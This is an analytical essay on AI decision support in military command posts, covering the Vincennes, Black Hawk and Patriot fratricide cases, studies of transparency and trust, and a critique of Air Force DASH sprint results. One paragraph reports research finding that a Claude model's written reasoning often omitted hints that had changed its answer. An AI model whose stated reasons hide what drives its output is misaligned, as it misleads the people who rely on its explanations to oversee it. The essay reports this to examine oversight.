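If all three read the same feed instead, and the feed is wrong 10% of the time, they are wrong together 10% of the time, and adding fifty more readers does not lower that rate. If the three repeat the feed in half of the cases and judge for themselves in the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

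Agreement among people reading the same feed is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. If hostile and harmless vehicles are equally common and each source is right 90% of the time, the odds that three independent observers who agree are right are 729 to 1 (0.9³ to 0.1³), compared with 9 to 1 for three people relying on one feed. A commander who hears three officers confirm a target over the radio may not know whether they identified it independently or read the same feed.

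A feed that is wrong only 2% of the time still leads to fewer mistakes than a majority vote of three independent observers. But when that majority is wrong, one observer disagrees with it in 27 of 28 cases, which gives the others a reason to look again. When the feed is wrong, its readers get no such warning because they all see the same error.

People's judgements can easily lose their independence even without software. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts such as crime figures. When students learned the others' estimates, their own became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Officers who hear each other's judgements over an intercom before forming their own are in a similar position, although the study did not involve combat.

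### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons-control system that could track many aircraft at once and send the tracks to other ships. The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens showing the combined picture.

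The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew believed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. All times are approximate and in GMT.

| Time | What the tapes and later analysis show | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner takes off, and the radar detects it 47 nautical miles away. | The crew treats it as unidentified and possibly hostile. |
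| 06:50 | One military transponder reply arrives, probably from another aircraft. | Operators report an Iranian F-14 fighter. |
| 06:51 | The airliner is 28 miles away. | The ship tells its headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles. |
| 06:52 | The airliner climbs through 10,000 feet. | The captain holds his fire at 20 miles. |
| 06:53 | It continues to climb and is about 15 miles away. | The captain decides to fire after hearing that the aircraft is descending. |
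| 06:54 | It is at 13,500 feet and 8 miles away. | Two missiles hit it. |

The F-14 label began with a single reply from a transponder, the device an aircraft uses to answer identification signals. The reply was in Mode II, a military format, with a code that Iranian F-14s used. The operator who received it had aimed his equipment at the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which handled both military and civilian flights, and its search window didn't follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew entered the airliner's track as an F-14, so the other officers saw this conclusion as part of the shared picture.

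One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the plane had left late.

The crew's recent experience was also misleading. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But commercial flights were common, with at least 1,775 passing through a single control centre in the week ending 13 July.

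The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to look at a number on a small display at each console to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The sailor who coordinated tactical information reported over the intercom that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Three others agreed with him, but investigators could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the report without checking his own display, and the captain's screen was set to show the gunboats.

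The flight illustrates all four problems. The captain and his adviser were watching different things, the map symbol did not show what the aircraft was doing, and several people repeated one mistake. The crew also assumed that the pilot knew they were addressing him and took his silence as hostile, although the American ships' warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft they were for.

Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that does not fit their expectations. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines whether the crew confused two track numbers. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* quotes as fact a version in which the captain asked about track 4474, which the computer had by then given to a US Navy jet descending over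 the Gulf of Oman. Flight 655 had become track 4131. If this is right, the crew correctly reported a descent, but for the wrong aircraft. The Postgraduate School paper treats this only as a possible explanation.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it determined the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered.

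### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civilian?

Aegis displayed the airliner's track first as "unidentified assumed hostile" and then, after an operator's report, as an F-14. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft; that remained a human judgement. This contradicts some recent papers on military AI, which state that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew overruled it.

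The data contradicted much of the crew's account. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and sending a Mode III transponder code, as an airliner would. But Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along commercial routes, so neither the flight path nor the code proved that the aircraft was civilian. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported in 1988 that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data. This fits the evidence better than the claim that the crew rejected a correct identification. The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use it as one.

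American officers were investigating their own forces, so the inquiry was not independent. Crowe also placed the main responsibility on Iran, and acknowledged only in 1992 that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. The findings about altitude and transponder codes are more reliable because they come from recorded data and contradict the crew's account.

The frigate Sides had tracked the same aircraft, but its captain, David Carlson, wrote in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that he had considered it no threat. He did not press the Vincennes to reconsider, so his dissent had no effect, though it might have broken the agreement among the cruiser's crew.

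### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, was supervising the airspace and had been in contact with both the fighters and the helicopters.

According to the US Air Force's accident investigation, one controller on the AWACS handled aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The helicopters had entered the zone but were still on the first controller's frequency, while the fighters were on the second's, so the two flights could not hear each other. The helicopters' transponders also sent the code for flights outside the zone, while the fighters checked for the code used inside it.

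The AWACS screens showed a friendly helicopter symbol. When the Black Hawks flew into the mountains and the radar lost them, the computer kept moving the symbol along their last known course. A controller eventually removed it, shortly before the lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact in that area. A second controller told the pilot that he saw nothing there. This controller later confirmed that there were radar returns but did not say whose they were.

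The fighters then flew past the helicopters to look at them. External fuel tanks made the helicopters resemble the Soviet-designed Hind, which Iraq used. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement about their type. The identification therefore had no independent check, even though both pilots saw the helicopters with their own eyes.

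In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, describes how each unit had adapted the written procedures to suit its daily work over nearly three years. Helicopter crews stayed on the familiar radio frequency, for example, and the AWACS controllers got used to this. Snook calls this "practical drift". Each change made sense within the unit, but when the units suddenly depended on each other, each expected the others to follow the original rules. He also argues that because so many people on the AWACS were watching the same airspace, everyone could assume that somebody else was responsible for the helicopters.

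Snook's explanation includes causes that a better display could not have fixed. A friendly symbol that stayed on the screen might have prevented the attack, but the units would still have had different radio habits and different ideas about who controlled the helicopters.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

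The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to include the aircraft's flight path. The Tornado's transponder did not respond, probably because of a power failure. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what it believed was self-defence. The crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than on false alarms.

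The battery also had no voice or data link to its battalion because its communications equipment had not arrived, so it could not easily compare its track with the wider air picture. A richer shared picture might well have saved the crew. The accident is therefore as much evidence for connecting units to each other as it is against relying on one feed.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the F/A-18 case in *Army of None* (2018). The operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile on their screen. A superior ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Everyone understood the order, but they had lost track of what the system would do as a result.

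A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust its software, and that this approach suited heavy missile attacks better than the war they were in. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. At those numbers, mistaking just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would add about four false missile tracks to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile tracks would be friendly aircraft.

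All three inquiries followed disasters, so they cannot show how often a shared picture prevents one. When a controller recognises a friendly helicopter in time, there is no accident to investigate. The cases can show how errors pass from one person to the next, but not that crews would do better with less information.

### Showing the machine's goals, reasons and forecasts

One proposed solution is to show users more of what the machine is doing. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which applies Endsley's three levels to the software. A display that follows the model might show the following for the vehicle at the wood.

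| Level | What the software displays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, plan and current action | "Stop the vehicle before the bridge. Proposed unit: Battery B." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it took into account | "Battery A is closer but has only six shells left." |
| 3 | Its forecast and how uncertain it is | "The vehicle reaches the bridge in 4 to 7 minutes. It may be a lorry." |

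Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles using software that proposed two plans for each mission. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software's first choice was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, people made better choices and trusted the system more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

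Participants could use the software's reasons to find the errors in this experiment because they had information that the software lacked and could compare its reasons with that information. But if a lorry were mislabelled as an armoured vehicle, correct reasoning from that label would look just as convincing as if the label were right.

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin found that explanations can also expose a flaw in a model. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of the 27 machine learning students who saw its results trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had determined its answers, only three still did. The students were unusually well qualified to understand the explanation, and snow is much easier to spot than most errors in a targeting system.

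More detail does not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy using route advice that was right 66% of the time. Seeing the reasons for the advice improved participants' decisions and reduced automation bias. A third group, which also saw when the software had received the information behind its advice, did worse and followed more wrong advice than the group that saw only the reasons. This casts some doubt on the idea that soldiers should always see how old a report is. However, soldiers can use the age of a report on a map to estimate roughly how far a vehicle may have moved, while participants in the experiment had to work out what the age of the information meant for a recommendation.

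Large studies outside the military also give reason for caution about showing people how a model works or explaining its answers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more information to process. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found no clear effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

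Language models add a difficulty at level 2, because the reasons they write may not be the ones that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models have replaced that model, so the percentage is out of date, but a staff that reads a model's reasons would need a comparable test for the model it uses. Otherwise it could be checking an explanation that has little to do with the recommendation.

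### Can past accuracy justify trust in a plan?

If explanations are an uncertain guide, a commander might prefer to ask how often the system has been right. Pfaff accepts this for recognition software. An analyst can check whether a vehicle was a tank, so a record of correct identifications is a good reason to trust the next one. Philosophers call the general approach reliabilism. The version Pfaff discusses uses four indicators: testing of the model, its robustness in varied conditions, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

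He argues that this is not enough when a system proposes a plan or predicts what the enemy intends. The commander cannot compare a plan with the facts before he has to choose. Even the result may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and another can succeed by coincidence. The enemy also adapts, so a system's past record may come from conditions that no longer exist.

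Pfaff also doesn't think commanders should simply accept plans that match their experience, because this would reinforce their biases and lead them to reject good but surprising ideas. His example is Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant took the city after leaving his supply lines behind and crossing the Mississippi without a secure line of retreat, contrary to accepted principles and the opinion of his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman. Pfaff concedes that Grant may have been gambling rather than reasoning better than everyone else, so even this famous success is weak evidence that the decision behind it was sound.

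His argument is strongest for a single plan and weaker for forecasts that a system makes often and people can check. Weather services, for example, test whether it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. An army could do the same with predictions such as "the enemy will attack this town within 48 hours". One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the attack comes and 0.64 if it does not, and a lower average over many forecasts is better. Such a record would give a commander some reason to trust the next forecast, provided the enemy and the conditions had not changed much. It would not show whether another plan would have worked better, because nobody can observe the result of a rejected plan.

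### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff proposes to assess people, software and data together by how well they fit their environment. He calls this approach "ecocognitive", by analogy with an animal such as a mosquito, whose imperfect senses and limited cognitive ability are good enough for its surroundings. Similarly, a modest system might serve a headquarters better than a powerful one that the staff cannot question or correct.

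| Kind of fit | Question | Examples of the proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Does the system make the situation intelligible? | Accuracy at the right level of detail, detection of anomalies, display of uncertainty, resistance to enemy detection |
| Inferential | Does it help people form and test plausible explanations? | How well an explanation covers the evidence, agrees with other knowledge, reflects current conditions and guides action |
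| Output and adaptability | Does it lead to good decisions, and do they improve with feedback? | Timeliness and correctness of decisions, response to new information and results |

Some of these are established quantities. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right (precision) with the share of real cases that the system finds (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

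The earlier classifier that found 18 of 20 missile launchers but also flagged 49 other vehicles has a precision of 27%, a recall of 90% and an F1 score of about 0.41. The F1 score weights a missed launcher and a false alarm equally, but a commander who fears a missile attack would weigh them differently from one who is worried about hitting civilians.

The inferential measures rely more on judgement. To assess plausibility, staff would list competing explanations and score how well each accounts for the evidence. On the Vincennes, the F-14 explanation would have scored well because it accounted for the transponder reply, the joint military airfield, the approach towards the ship, the aircraft's silence and the intelligence warnings. The method could have helped only if it had made someone read the altitude from the console and enter it as evidence against the F-14 explanation. If staff had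 entered "descending", as they believed, that explanation would have scored higher.

A similar problem affects "cognitive resonance", a measure from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz that Pfaff includes in his approach. It runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. Some agreement helps the software pursue the commander's goals. But a system could also score highly by telling a commander what he already believes, and Pfaff criticises trust based on experience for the same problem.

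His third group of measures brings back part of the approach he finds insufficient. He acknowledges that a decision can be fully assessed only after it has been carried out. Feedback collected over many decisions is a track record, although it covers the whole headquarters and not just the model.

Pfaff presents these as measures that evaluators could use. They would still have to find out whether two staffs give the same system similar scores, whether headquarters with higher scores make better decisions, and whether anyone can calculate the scores in the minutes before a strike. They could begin by giving several staffs the same exercise, planting an error in the shared feed and seeing whether the scores predict who catches it. Until then, the measures are more useful as a list of questions for designers than as a reason to trust a particular plan.

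### Is full sharing the wrong goal?

Stanton and colleagues hold that compatible knowledge is enough for a team, and that trying to give everyone the same understanding is both impossible and unhelpful. They would object to the assumption, behind much of this discussion, that team members should share the same understanding.

The accidents support much of this. The Vincennes' captain needed only the aircraft's altitude from his air-warfare adviser's console, and the reports he received of it were correct until about half a minute before he decided to fire. On the AWACS, one controller had spoken to the helicopters, and the other needed to know that they were inside the zone. Sending every officer all the available data would have made either fact harder to find.

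There is also a theoretical reason not to share everything at once. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, whose work Pfaff uses in his account of distributed knowledge, simulated groups of simple computer agents in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). When the agents communicated intensively from the start, the group quickly settled on one interpretation and kept it even when the evidence favoured another. The group explored more possibilities when the agents formed their own views before communicating. Hutchins's agents were far simpler than a staff, but the result fits the arithmetic of independent observers. A headquarters could apply it by having a second analyst record his judgement before seeing the software's label.

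Compatible knowledge still requires people with different jobs to agree on some facts. If the fire-support officer believes that a vehicle is hostile and the platoon leader believes it is an ambulance, they have to agree on what it is before anyone fires. People also need to know who has the missing information and recognise when it has not arrived, which the AWACS controllers failed to do.

Researchers do not yet know how much a team that includes software needs to share. The National Academies list this question as a research objective and expect the answer to vary with the task, the number of people and AI systems, and the different speeds at which they work.

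## What have exercises and trials measured?

Armed forces claim large gains from AI in command posts, and most of the figures come from their own exercises. Exercises are more realistic than laboratory studies of students because trained crews use working software on tasks close to their real jobs. But the organisers usually want the software to succeed, and they choose which results to publish.

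The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) offers the most data to examine. Its organisers have compared crews with and without software since April 2025 and have published some of the figures.

### How a DASH sprint works

The crews consist mainly of air battle managers, who follow the air picture on screens and direct aircraft. The Air Force's Transformational Model divides command into 52 decisions, and each of the first three sprints dealt with one of them. For the vehicle at the edge of the wood, a crew in DASH 1 would have worked out what it could do, such as strike the vehicle or keep watching. In DASH 2 the crew would have chosen a weapon, and in DASH 3 it would have worked out what else the strike needed, such as a tanker aircraft, jamming and a safe route.

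A reporter who watched part of DASH 2 describes the method in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Over two weeks, programmers from several companies write a tool for the decision and try it in 45-minute simulated battles. They often sit next to the battle managers, who tell them what is wrong with the tool. The Air Force runs the sprints at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies and allied officers to take part.

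| Event | Decision tested | Participants | Comparison | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | US and Canadian battle managers, five software teams | Crews without the tools, then with them in a similar scenario | Crews with software decided seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use against an identified target | US battle managers, seven software teams | Crews without tools and crews with them | Software took about 8 seconds and crews 16 minutes; 10 options against 3 |
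| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which supporting forces, routes and timing a plan needs | US, Canadian and British operators, seven software teams | Software and crews | Under a minute against about 19 minutes; 97% of the best software's plans viable against 48% of the crews' |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force operators, seven software teams | A crew's pace with the tools and its pace a week earlier | Five or six tasks in the time of one |
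| DASH, July 2026 | Battle management by a joint crew, with rules that change during the battle | Air Force crew led by a Space Force officer, company developers | Runs without and with the companies' tools | No figures |

The figures come from press releases and interviews with officers who took part in the programme or helped run it. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, wrote most of the releases.

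### How much faster?

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the programme, on the results of DASH 1. With the software, the crews' average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Only the decision-time result measures people and software working together. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* says the software doubled the number of problems that humans could address, which Cannon had not claimed.

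The crews in DASH 1 worked first without the tools and then with them, so some of the gain may come from having already practised on a similar scenario. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could inflate the figure. Experimenters usually control for this by having half of the crews start with the tools.

Accounts of how much faster the software was than human operators in DASH 2 range from 16 to 120 times. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software needed "roughly eight seconds" to generate its options and the operators 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, told DefenseScoop that the machines' recommendations came 16 times faster. An airman who took part said the unaided process took about 10 minutes, which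 would make eight seconds a 75-fold improvement.

The counts of options vary just as much. The general's figures were 10 options against 3, a little over three times as many, while Ohlund spoke of a thirty-fold increase. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Each tool therefore averaged about 300 solutions per problem, about 100 times the crews' three.

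These figures may describe different tools or different points in the process. Cutting 16 minutes sixteen-fold leaves one minute, which could be the time a person needs to read the software's answer and choose. But Ohlund was talking about the machines' recommendations, and somebody may have confused "16 minutes" with "sixteen-fold". Ohlund's figures for DASH 3 may not match either. He described the software as "up to 90% faster", but if he meant 90% less time, 19 minutes would shrink to 1.9 minutes, not to the "under one minute" he mentioned in the same statement.

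The claim that the software generated options faster is believable, because a computer can combine aircraft, weapons and routes in seconds, and every sprint with published figures supports it. How quickly a crew reaches a sound decision also depends on how long it takes to read the options. If a battle manager spends 30 seconds on each, checking all ten takes 5 minutes and 8 seconds, including the software's 8 seconds, which is about three times faster than 16 minutes. Checking only the first takes 38 seconds, which is 25 times faster. Reading all 300 would take two and a half hours.

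A user with more than a handful of options depends on how well the software ranks them. The tools in DASH 2 ranked their recommendations, often with reasons, but the published results do not show how many options the crews read before they chose.

### Options that would not have worked

The general said the options in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable", The War Zone reported. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software proposed without accounting for cloud that would have blinded the sensor. He thought two weeks was too short to build in the necessary checks, and he expected that people would have to review the output for the foreseeable future.

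According to the Air Force, the software was about as accurate as the crews. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, but he did not report a test of the correction. If that company's tool had also produced 6,000 options, about 1,800 would have been invalid, or fewer than 600 at the rate he predicted.

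However, the average error rate across all options is a poor measure of the danger, because an invalid option ranked 250th will probably go unnoticed, while one ranked first may become an order. The Air Force has not published the error rate for the top one or two recommendations, which would be more useful to a battle manager.

Captain Steven Mohan, one of the participating battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. The companies also had trouble combining different sources into one data layer, which the Army is trying to do with NGC2.

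### The 97% and the 48%

The most quoted comparison in the series comes from DASH 3. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) includes Ohlund's description of software that produced plans in under a minute. The best solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid. Crews typically needed around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

People who repeat the 97% result often leave out that it was the best tool's score. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) gives it as the result for the AI systems in general. Seven teams took part, and the Air Force has not published the other scores or the average. The highest of seven scores also tends to overstate how well the winning tool performs. If every tool produced viable plans 80% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 89%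 by chance. The Air Force could have compared the best tool with the best crew or tested the winner again on new problems.

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* adds that the winning tool came from a single company, which had standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem. If so, the published time of one minute leaves out the work people did to prepare the reports, which would arrive unsorted in a real operation.

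The crews' 48% is surprisingly low for trained operators, and the task may explain some of it. The sprints include satellites, warships and cyber operations, which air battle managers do not normally control. After DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The DASH 3 crews also mixed junior and senior operators, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. So the 48% may partly reflect generalists doing work that a full headquarters would divide among specialists. Software that covers every service's weapons could greatly help such a crew, but the comparison does not show that it would outperform a complete staff.

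Henley does not say who judged which plans were viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. An evaluator who has spent two weeks improving a tool may judge its plans more generously than a stranger would. A blind test would avoid this bias by putting every plan in the same format and hiding its source.

According to War on the Rocks, a plan is viable if it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A viable plan can still be a poor one, for example if it sends six aircraft to destroy one lorry.

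Weather is another weak point because the simulation could not fully include it. The organisers instead used "white cards", in which a person announced an airfield closure or a delay. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the sprints, told SIGNAL Media that weather data was a key focus of DASH 3, while Ohlund said in the release that weather was not a primary focus. Either way, announcing an airfield closure does not test whether software can detect that cloud will block an infrared sensor's view, so the 97% does not show that developers had fixed the fault the general described after DASH 2.

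### Did the sprints test the team or the machine?

The series is named after human-machine teaming, but most of its published results compare software with people. To find out what teaming adds, the organisers would need to test crews alone, software alone, and crews using the software on the same problems, with the same judges. DASH 1 provides a team result for speed. In DASH 2, crews worked with and without tools. The Air Force says it measured their speed, quantity and quality, but the figures it released mostly describe the software. For DASH 3, it gave no team score for speed or viability.

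A human-machine team might not have done better than the best tool alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled, combinations on average did worse than the better partner alone, and here the gap between the partners was unusually large. A crew whose own plans are viable 48% of the time might spoil some good plans by editing them, but it might also improve many. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point for the crew's own work. That sounds like useful teamwork, but nobody has published scores for the plans after the crews edited them.

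Safety depends on whether the crew stops the tool's bad plans. If a tool offers 100 plans and 97 are viable, a crew that approves everything will score 97%, the same as the tool. A more careful crew might stop two of the three bad plans but wrongly reject five good ones. It would carry out 92 good plans instead of 97 and so look worse on that measure, even though it let through one bad plan instead of three. The organisers should therefore report both how many bad plans the crews stopped and how many good ones they rejected.

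Errors are so rare that a crew would have to review more than 300 recommendations to see ten bad plans. Experimenters could speed this up by planting errors, as Skitka did with her students. For example, they could include ten recommendations to use infrared weapons in cloudy areas in a set of 50 and count how many the crew approves.

Nguyen also said that she began as a sceptic and grew to trust the tool, which the Air Force presents as a success. Her increased trust is a success if it matches the tool's accuracy, but rising trust in a tool that still produces bad options can also be a sign that users trust it too much. Users can also trust a tool too little. The War Zone recalls earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

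The human's role is also changing. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a "human in the loop" helps to create the decision, while a "human on the loop" receives recommendations that the computer has sorted and prioritised, then makes some final decisions. (Other writers use "on the loop" for someone who supervises a system that can act on its own.) A person on the loop in Ohlund's sense has less reason to look at the underlying data. If the Air Force moves towards this role, results from crews that built their own plans with the software's help will not show how well people catch errors when they only choose from a list.

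### Three tools in a row

The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH, combined the tasks of the first three sprints in May 2026. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. About 100 people took part, according to the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, and four allied nations sent observers.

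The only speed figure comes from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tools it completed five or six in that time, or one roughly every 8 to 12 minutes. This figure describes a team, which makes it more relevant than the times in seconds and minutes from the earlier sprints. But Sochia's team had also gained a week of experience, and he did not say how many of the faster decisions were good.

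In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley reports a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the plans during the second week but gives no numbers. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that Ohlund said in July that the analysis was still under way and the first trends resembled those of earlier sprints.

Each simulation used tools from different companies, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. This setup lets the Air Force replace a weak tool without rebuilding the rest and avoids dependence on one supplier. It also requires more testing. If each of the three tasks has three competing tools, there are 27 possible combinations, and every update to a tool changes some of them.

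A good result for one tool does not show that the whole chain works, because the last tool may produce a workable plan for the wrong weapon. If the first two tools were each right 90% of the time and the third 97%, their errors were independent, and nobody corrected them, the whole plan would be right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.97). MASH was the right kind of event to measure the whole chain's accuracy, and the final analysis may include that result.

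### The July 2026 sprint and the missing report

The Air Force announced the results of its next sprint on 8 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. A solicitation on FedOps, a federal contracts site, had scheduled the sprint for 13 to 23 July. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. This addition is useful because software that has ranked its options under one set of rules may leave an option at the top after the rules forbid it.

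Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Elizabeth Frost, who led the sprint for the research laboratory, said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but the release contains no workload scores. It describes a program that showed companies and operators the results of each trial as soon as it ended. Such quick feedback is very useful for improving a tool but less useful for judging one, since developers can adjust their software to the scenario and measures used in the trials. A separate test with unfamiliar scenarios would show how much of the improvement carries over.

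The data for better answers probably exist, because the 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies human performance for the research laboratory, collected data on performance, workload and teaming in DASH 2. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows its specialists and their laboratory colleagues analysing operators' workload on 22 July 2026. The wing does not appear to have publicly released a technical report on any of the sprints. Such a report would normally state how many crews and problems each result is based on, how the judges scored the plans, and how widely the results varied.

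The Air Force has a good reason to run the sprints as it does. Finney told DefenseScoop that they help the service work out exactly what software it needs before it buys any. For that purpose, it may be enough to learn that a tool confuses two types of message, or that battle managers want to see the reasons for a ranking next to it. A rough comparison is a problem only when officials use it as evidence of how crews would perform in a war.

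### Dynamic Front: 1,500 targets a day

The field exercises involve many more people, and their organizers publish even less. Dynamic Front 2026, an artillery exercise in Europe, brought together nearly 2,000 American and almost 4,000 allied troops. Soldiers tried out an early version of an Army-built AI system that connects scattered reports. For example, it might link shipping movements, power cuts and supply deliveries, and flag them as possible preparations for an attack.

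The news site Dagens gives no figure for how many targets the soldiers processed in the exercise or how often they and the software agreed. It does report an expectation and a goal. Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, expects a war in Europe to require processing "upwards of 1,500 targets a day", or about one every 58 seconds around the clock. The Army also wants its AI and its analysts to agree on as many as 90% to 95% of a large set of targets.

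Pickler called 1,500 targets a day "beyond the human scope", and he may well be right about finding them in raw data. Checking them is more manageable. At five minutes per target, it would take 125 hours of work a day, or about 16 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Five minutes may be enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but probably not to establish what a building is currently used for.

The agreement target needs some care as well. Suppose the analyst and the software each have to label an object as hostile or harmless, each is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Then

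agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

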